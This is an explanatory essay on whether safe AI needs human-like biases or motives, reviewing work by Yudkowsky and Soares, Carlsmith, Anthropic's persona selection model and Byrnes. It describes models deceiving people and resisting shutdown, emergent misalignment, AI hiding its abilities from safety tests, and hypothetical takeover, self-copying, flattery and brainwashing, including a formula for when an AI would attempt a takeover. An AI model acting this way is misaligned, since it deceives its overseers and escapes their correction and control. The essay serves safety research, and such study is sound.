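Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose in *BIASeD* that AI should understand human biases and possibly copy some of them. They describe a spam filter that used two habits of human reasoning. When A implies B, people tend to assume that B also implies A, and that without A there is no B. Both assumptions are logical errors, but the filter did better than leading alternatives when trained on a small, unbalanced set of examples.

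Gulati and colleagues also suggest that biases could improve collaboration. For example, people might trust an AI more if it has a status quo bias, because it recommends small changes. However, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that an AI that imitates human fallibility can seem untrustworthy.

Few of these claims concern safety. Making a spam filter more accurate doesn't make it easier to control, and greater trust is a benefit only if the AI is trustworthy. Helping users notice their own biases could make decisions safer, but an AI can do that without sharing them. One of Fabi and Hagendorff's proposals does bear on safety. They suggest choosing training examples that show ethically desirable behaviour. They call this a bias too, but it is a deliberate choice of what to teach and requires no error of judgment.

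### When the AI can do better

An AI with human biases would be less useful. Planning a takeover and planning a hospital draw on many of the same skills, so an AI that is bad at one will probably be bad at the other. Confirmation bias would make it a worse scientist, including in research on AI safety. Risk aversion may reduce its usefulness less. Forethought points out that employers already pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take sensible risks with a fund's money, and people could give AIs similar incentives.

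Competition makes the loss of usefulness harder to accept. A company whose AI underestimates every budget will lose customers to one whose AI doesn't, so the limits would probably have to apply to all developers. Inspectors could measure storage fairly easily, but checking that every company's AI had enough confirmation bias would be much harder. Limited systems might still be useful for research in a secure setting, where they wouldn't have to compete.

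A bias might also fade after developers put it in, because later training that rewards correct answers would work against it. Omission bias already tends to be weaker in larger models, and Lee and colleagues reduced it further with prompts to consider moral principles first. Some of those prompts also pushed models towards the opposite error, a preference for action. A capable AI could correct its own planning fallacy by looking up how long similar projects took, a well-known remedy that its training data almost certainly describes.

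Even a bias that lasts may not have the same effects as its human counterpart. Huang and colleagues caution that biases in language models resemble human ones in behaviour but have different causes, and they recommend rechecking findings for each new family of models. A developer who used stories about injured deer to train an AI to have omission bias couldn't assume that the bias would also stop the AI from copying itself to another computer.

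Some limits only hide what a system can do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Alan Turing's description of a machine that can do arithmetic correctly but makes deliberate mistakes to pass for human. Imitating human limits well also requires a lot of knowledge about people, because the mistakes have to be ones a person would make. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) notes that this kind of imitation works only while any superhuman ability stays hidden. It contrasts artificial stupidity with a rival approach that would enhance the abilities of people and machines and keep correcting the problems that arise.

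Hidden ability is a serious problem for safety testing, because testers need to know what a system can do at its best. If developers train an AI to perform worse than it can, a low score on a test of dangerous skills will be harder to interpret. Limiting the hardware at least removes some of the ability instead of hiding it.

An AI's biases can also spread to its users. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) that models already strengthen human biases and pass them back to users. An AI with a strong status quo bias could affect patients in thousands of hospitals at once, far more than a single doctor with the same bias could.

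Finally, human biases don't reliably stop people from doing harm. People who plan coups are prone to the planning fallacy, yet some coups have succeeded. Limited power, laws and other people stop most of those who would do great harm, but an AI with the same biases wouldn't automatically face any of these obstacles.

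## Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

An AI probably doesn't need human-like motives to be safe, as long as it refuses to seize power and lets people correct it. It would need values much closer to ours if people handed it control of the future. Human-like motives wouldn't guarantee safety either, because people's decency may depend partly on living among others with about as much power.

A system's motives are whatever leads it to prefer some actions or outcomes to others. An AI could have every known human cognitive bias and still have motives that no person has.

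### The case that alien motives are fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, breaks their central argument into steps:

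1. Current methods will give an AI a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligence could get what it most wants, because it could take over the world and reshape it.
4. A superintelligence built this way would therefore take over and create an almost worthless world.

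On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares supports the first step with an analogy to evolution. He explains that people evolved a taste for sugar and fat because it once led them to eat healthily. Then they invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. An AI's drives might likewise make it helpful in training but lead it to behave quite differently once it has new options.

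The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable. According to a page on the book's website, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Sable is trained in a way that makes it tend to pursue knowledge and skill and never waste a scarce resource. These habits help Sable solve the mathematics problems it is set, but it also pursues knowledge beyond what the problems require, without anything like a person's joy in learning.

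The second step doesn't require an AI to hate people. Its values only have to leave out something important. Suppose people divide 100 units of resources between comfort (*c*) and freedom (*f*), and value the result at

√(*c* × *f*)

An even split is worth 50 to them. An AI that cares only about comfort and controls two units will move them from freedom to comfort, which lowers the value to √(52 × 48), or about 49.96. If the same AI controls all 100 units, it will spend them all on comfort, and the value will fall to zero. The AI's values are equally wrong in both cases, but it does more damage when it has more power.

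Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many preferences to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. It could then always use a little more matter and energy, including whatever people need to live.

A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic after writing his essay, focuses on whether strange motives would lead an AI to seize power, though he also doubts that AIs will have such motives in the first place.

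### A cast of characters

Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of genes until recently. But a language model learns what "honesty" means early, during pre-training. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will shape its motives, although a model can know what honesty is without caring about it.

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develop a related idea in more detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the fact that predicting text often means predicting people. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. In pre-training, models therefore learn to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional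 heroes and villains, and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In a simplified form,

P(character after training) ∝ P(character before) × P(response | prompt, character)

Suppose the model starts with a 97% probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and a 3% probability that it is a saboteur. Developers then train it on an example in which the Assistant slips a security flaw into a program without telling the user. If an honest programmer would do this 1% of the time and a saboteur 50% of the time, the probability of a saboteur rises to

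0.03 × 0.5 / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.01) ≈ 61%

A model that learns to act like a saboteur when it writes code would probably behave badly outside programming too. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to have the user ask for insecure code in the training prompts. An honest programmer and a saboteur would both supply it, so the example is little evidence about the Assistant's character. When researchers rewrote the prompts this way, training on the same insecure code no longer made the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who would learn to bully if praised for real bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a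 school play.

The same reasoning explains some stranger results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on written statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

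Assistants also describe themselves as human in ways that developers had no obvious reason to encourage. Claude has explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Claude Opus 4, when given the opening words of a confession to a secret goal, said that it wanted to make paperclips, a goal familiar from stories about AI takeover.

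These remarks are weaker evidence than the training experiments. Phrases like "our ancestors" are common in writing about evolution, so a model could repeat them without simulating a human character. It is harder to explain why training a model to write insecure code also led it to threaten humanity unless something connects the two behaviors, and a simulated character is a plausible connection.

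Measurements of internal activity support the same conclusion. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how badly the model behaved. The pattern also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the narrow training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

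In other models, researchers found a direction in the internal activity that separates the Assistant from other personas. Helpful, professional personas lie near the Assistant's end. The same direction exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may detect patterns from pre-training more easily than those formed later, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

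### Is anyone behind the character?

Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. Similarly, the model's limitations keep it from portraying a competent assistant perfectly.

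That may well be right, and it fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's human-sounding but false account of how it added two numbers. But it also makes the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour counts as a flaw in the performance, researchers need to say in advance what behaviour would count against the theory.

For safety, the most important question is whether anything besides the character has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

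- **A creature behind a mask.** The network has its own, possibly alien, goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction.
- **An operating system.** The network runs the simulation and wants nothing. All the goals belong to the character, so developers who understood the character could predict how the assistant would act.
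- **A router.** The network has a simple mechanism that switches between characters. The switching may serve a purpose that none of the characters has.

A router that chooses which character a model simulates could deceive people even if no character lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know about them, so a test for dishonest characters would find nothing wrong.

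One experiment shows how difficult it is to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. The user would ask Claude a question about dice if the coin came up heads, or request a program to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. Claude continued the *user's* message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test.

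The result counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text, but it fits two explanations. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, including other people's lines.

Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training will tend to reuse characters, because adapting an existing skill is easier than learning a new one. But they point out that networks can learn to pursue goals without human examples, as AlphaZero did in chess, so much heavier post-training could produce goals that belong to no character. They did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether it will remain as useful.

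Carlsmith is also torn. He notes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task or protecting their harmlessness. He thinks anyone who treats a model's strange misbehaviour as evidence for alien motives should also count its ordinary good behaviour as evidence against them. Yet some reasoning traces from tests of scheming strike him as creepy, and he considers it quite plausible that fully understanding current models would reveal very strange motives.

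Even if the persona model is right, a human-like character isn't necessarily a safe one. The characters a model can play include tyrants and murderous robots. Even a decent person would resist being killed or brainwashed, whereas developers want an assistant that accepts being switched off or retrained. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, including AIs with traits that are rare in people, such as comfort with having no lasting memory. They cite an experiment in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pre-training made the assistant behave better, and including more descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

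### Refusing to take over

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI's motives will be alien and that the world it most wants would be worthless to us. But he argues that people can avoid building an AI whose favourite world matters so much.

Carlsmith uses two of Yudkowsky's terms. A *sovereign* AI is one that people trust to optimise the whole future without further correction. Its values would have to be almost exactly right, because small errors grow under extreme optimisation, as in the example of comfort and freedom. A *corrigible* AI only has to avoid what he calls "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He thinks an AI can reliably reject these without sharing our idea of a good future.

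Whether an AI goes rogue depends on more than what it would do with power. Carlsmith names four factors: how much it wants the power (ambition, *A*), how much it dislikes failing (*F*), how averse it is to rogue actions in themselves (inhibition, *I*), and how content it is with its best alternative (satisfaction, *S*). If *p* is the chance that a takeover would succeed, a simple way to combine them is to say that the AI tries only if

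*p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *S*

With *A* = 10, *F* = 10, *I* = 3 and *S* = 1, the AI tries only if its chance of success is above 70%. Developers could keep it safe by limiting its opportunities. But if it is 99% sure of success, fear of failure hardly matters, and inhibition (*I*) would have to be at least 8.8 to stop it.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so any unsatisfied preference would be enough reason to attempt one. He considers this less likely for AIs of intermediate ability, which he most wants to make safe because people could then use them to help with later generations of AI.

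Human-like goals don't remove the need for inhibition, because the inequality doesn't depend on whether the AI's ambition is alien. An AI that wanted to end human disease could do more if it controlled the world's laboratories, just as an AI with a strange goal could do more if it controlled the world's factories. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting a takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term values, though such an AI would do something good with the world afterwards.

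The inhibition he has in mind concerns actions, not outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and may refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing leads to five lies later. An AI that treated obedience in this way would accept an instruction to shut down, even though it could then follow no more instructions.

Carlsmith's main example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts match throughout training but differ in some other cases. The AI will be annoyingly precise if the only difference is that schmonesty treats a rounded number as a lie, but it could be dangerous if schmonesty doesn't count false statements to auditors as lies. So we can't tell how dangerous the AI is just from knowing that its concept differs from ours.

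Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A network can classify new photographs of cats well enough for practical use even though it processes them in a strange way and makes some errors that no person would. Creating the *most* cat-like image possible is a harder test, because the search favours images that exploit flaws in the network's concept of a cat. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting rogue actions is more like classifying photographs. An honest person checks that a plan is honest enough and then chooses it for other reasons, without looking for the most honest plan possible.

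This distinction is useful, but the comparison with image networks is only partly reassuring. The pneumonia network, for example, did worse on X-rays from a new hospital system. Carlsmith agrees that an AI capable of destroying the world has to meet a far higher standard than an image classifier.

### The difficulties he accepts

People want AIs to do many tasks that involve long-term results, such as running a profitable company for ten years. Carlsmith concedes that such tasks will give some AIs a reason to seek power, so a prohibition has to hold against a capable system with a reason to get around it. If developers forbid the AI to lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. If they also forbid it to copy itself to other computers, it may persuade a person to do the copying.

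It is also hard to decide how strong a prohibition should be. If it is too weak, a large enough reward will outweigh it. If it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the tiny chance that any sentence it writes is a lie, and be of little use. Carlsmith prefers strong but finite prohibitions, so developers have to find the right strength.

Some researchers think an advanced AI would discard prohibitions, such as a rule against lying, because they make its choices inconsistent over time. An agent that refuses to tell one lie today and then has to tell five tomorrow isn't minimising lies by any fixed measure, and others might exploit its inconsistency. Carlsmith replies that the mathematical arguments don't show how much this would harm the agent. A person who wants to succeed usually gains more from charm or energy than from making every preference consistent.

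His most important concession is that alien motives are harder to predict. Developers can train an AI only in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue, and then have to trust it in situations where it does. If it were honest for the same reasons as a person, developers could use their experience of people to guess what it would do. If it has a mix of unfamiliar drives instead, they know less about how it will behave in a new situation, and may find it harder to tell whether it is only pretending to be aligned.

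Yudkowsky and Soares think the jump will be enormous, because a superintelligence's greater intelligence and wider options would constantly put it in situations unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to shrink it. They could raise an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. Or they could keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that the AI couldn't tell which tasks were being checked.

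Both proposals depend on developers being careful and able to judge the AI's work. They also do little about an AI that learns to recognise tests. But Carlsmith is right that the book's argument needs an extra step. There are arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimisation, but he knows of no comparable argument that slightly wrong *inhibitions* lead to a takeover, and would welcome one.

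He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives. If early AIs turn out this way, he wants people to use them to find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Old concepts in new cases

Some instructions depend on concepts that people haven't finished working out. In a 2026 essay on what he calls human-like philosophy, Carlsmith argues that a safe AI will have to extend some human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse.

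People extend their principles whenever they meet a case that their rules don't settle. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong may wonder whether this rules out medical experiments on pigs. They compare the case with others, adjust the principle, and perhaps change their mind about something they used to accept. Carlsmith suspects that such questions may have no objectively correct answer, so even a perfectly logical AI could extend the same principle in a way that people would reject. Learning to extend principles as people do might be more like growing up in a culture than like learning mathematics.

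His main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI could write 1,000 accurate summaries of a political dispute and predict what each would lead a particular reader to believe. It has to choose one. Existing ideas about manipulation come from people who could rarely predict each other so well, and they don't make clear which summaries would be unfair. A superintelligence would have to extend those ideas to cases that its users might not understand.

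In such cases, Carlsmith accepts that an AI may have to be considerably more human-like than his argument about schmonesty suggests. Two concepts of manipulation can classify bribery and blackmail the same way but classify the 1,000 summaries differently. If the AI also extends its concept to new cases differently than humans do, that adds to the initial difference.

He limits this claim in several ways. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone is forbidden, or that it shouldn't secretly copy itself to another computer. People get many philosophical questions wrong without causing a catastrophe, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. People also disagree about how to extend their concepts, so someone has to decide whose way the AI should follow.

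Carlsmith would therefore postpone most difficult questions until safe AIs can help with them. Manipulation is hard to postpone, because the AIs helping with this research could already be able to manipulate the researchers. He expects a superintelligence to be able to work out what people would count as manipulation, but the greater worry is whether it would act on the answer.

### Drives that people are born with

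The essay *endogenous alignment* points out that parents can teach a child not to hit partly because the child already cares what they think. It recommends the work of Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the organisation Astera, who wants to find out which inborn drives make people kind and adapt them for AI.

Byrnes has a different kind of AI in mind from today's language models. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience, much like a neural network. The other is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the goals and rewards that guide the learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that someone has built an AI that learns as the brain does, and asks which rewards its programmers should give it. Such an AI wouldn't get its character from human text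 as the Assistant does, so the evidence for persona selection offers little reassurance about how it would behave. Byrnes assumes that the first version would be a "ruthless sociopath", willing to lie and cheat for its rewards.

He proposes that four human drives come from the same basic mechanism. The drives differ in whether someone sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and in whether the other person is thinking about them.

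| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good | Approval reward: being liked or admired feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: annoying them feels good |

As a rough formula,

reward = *f* × (how good the other person feels)

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Byrnes would leave out the two hostile drives, most simply by fixing *f* so that it is always positive. He thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But people may understand others' emotions partly by briefly feeling them, so an AI that lacked spite altogether might misread spiteful people. He thinks it might need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

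Approval reward can work even when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes describes a conversation with someone called Zoe, whose mood affects his own while they pay attention to each other, which makes him want Zoe to like him and what he does. He thinks people also come to imagine how those they admire would see them, and that this produces pride and a sense of being an honest or helpful person.

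Byrnes rejects simply copying human drives into an AI for two reasons. These drives normally develop in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed, so they could produce different behaviour in a machine. People also have many drives that nobody should want in a powerful AI, such as bloodlust and the pursuit of status.

Copying only sympathy reward, the nicest drive, wouldn't work either. The AI would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes wants approval reward to counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting what people want for themselves.

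### Three ways it could go wrong

An AI's sympathy could be misdirected. People respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, which usually leads them to care about other people and ignore bacteria. They disagree about cases in between, such as flies and bees, and they sometimes stop empathising with someone because it feels unpleasant. An AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AI to respond to people in particular, and rely on people to ask it to treat animals well.

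The desire for good outcomes could also gradually override the pride in good conduct. In a dialogue Byrnes wrote between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist imagines an AI that wants maximum pleasure but also follows social norms. Even if the AI never breaks a norm, its actions over many years might shift the norms until they permit what it wanted all along.

The optimist replies that an AI with foresight would notice the pattern, and that its pride would count against that too. Overwhelmingly strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. The pessimist agrees but points out that nobody knows what that strength is. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't insoluble in principle, though getting the balance wrong could still ruin the plan.

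He still worries that people may stay decent only while they can hold each other to account, and the AI he imagines could overpower everyone.

### Would decency survive absolute power?

In *alexander and yudkowsky on agi goals*, the writer Scott Alexander puts a version of this question to Yudkowsky. He describes a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Most people learn some of each, while a sociopath learns only the second. Alexander thinks a sociopath with absolute power would steal constantly, but that ethics would restrain at least a few people with the same power.

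He also suggests how a real aversion to stealing might arise. A five-year-old who tries to steal only when nobody is looking gets caught anyway, because five-year-olds are bad at judging when they are being watched. The rule "never steal" then works better, and the child may never revise it. Yudkowsky objects that this account treats people as blank slates shaped by reward and punishment, and leaves out their innate instincts. If Yudkowsky is right, punishing an AI for stealing might teach it only to avoid getting caught.

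The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue doubts that the human instincts would be enough either, arguing that people behave well largely to avoid losing the admiration they want. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. But the pessimist's worry is that a superintelligence could come up with lies that nobody would detect. If it craved admiration, it could also brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

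The optimist replies that pride can motivate good behavior even when fear of exposure can't. People try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash into approving of them. Examining his own motives, Byrnes finds that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and is happy to disagree openly with people who will think less of him for it. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval.

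The disagreement can be put as an inequality. Suppose an AI tells a lie only if

gain from the lie > *q* × shame if caught + loss of pride

where *q* is its chance of getting caught. If the gain is 1, the shame is 100 and it has no pride at stake, the AI lies whenever *q* is below 1%. A person can seldom be so sure of escaping detection, but a superintelligence might be sure all the time. If lying also costs it 2 in lost pride, it won't tell this lie even when *q* is zero. It would still tell one that gained it 1,000, so pride raises the same problem of weight as Carlsmith's prohibitions.

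The pessimist answers that pride may not last without occasional contact with real disapproval. People can start to behave badly when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great, though not absolute, power in Singapore. If people do need contact with disapproval, the optimist hopes programmers could find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AI.

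Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. The evidence on both sides is thin, consisting mostly of his own introspection and a few examples of people with power. Those people are also an imperfect comparison, because even a ruler with no rivals needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, while a superintelligence might not need anyone.

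### Pride in the right things

Byrnes suspects that the right way to make an AI value honesty is to start with something it enjoys for its own sake. Someone might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire people who share his love. An AI that valued honesty only because its favourite people approved of honesty might learn to *seem* honest instead, because that is easier. Byrnes would rather give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that it came to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

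He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits it resembles him. Its job would be to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AIs and to explain the options to people, even when they don't want to hear them. He hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse. People might also ignore the AI's advice, however sound it was.

Caution alone wouldn't produce this kind of honesty. In a discussion of Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, Byrnes imagines an AI advising people on how to stop another AI from destroying the world. It can give honest advice, which they might reject, or tell them what they want to hear and collect a guaranteed $500. Nobody would find out in time if the advice was bad. An AI that would give up a chance of taking over for a guaranteed payment may also flatter people to get one.

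Byrnes also rejects the corrigible assistant that Carlsmith favours, at least for a brain-like AI. He expects such an AI to flatter people if it wants their approval now, and to brainwash them if it wants their approval in the end. The two disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Carlsmith hopes for a period in which AIs that learned from human text are useful but can't easily take over, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on their motives. Byrnes assumes an AI that starts out ruthless and may soon be able to overpower everyone, which leaves much less time to find out whether its pride in being honest is real.
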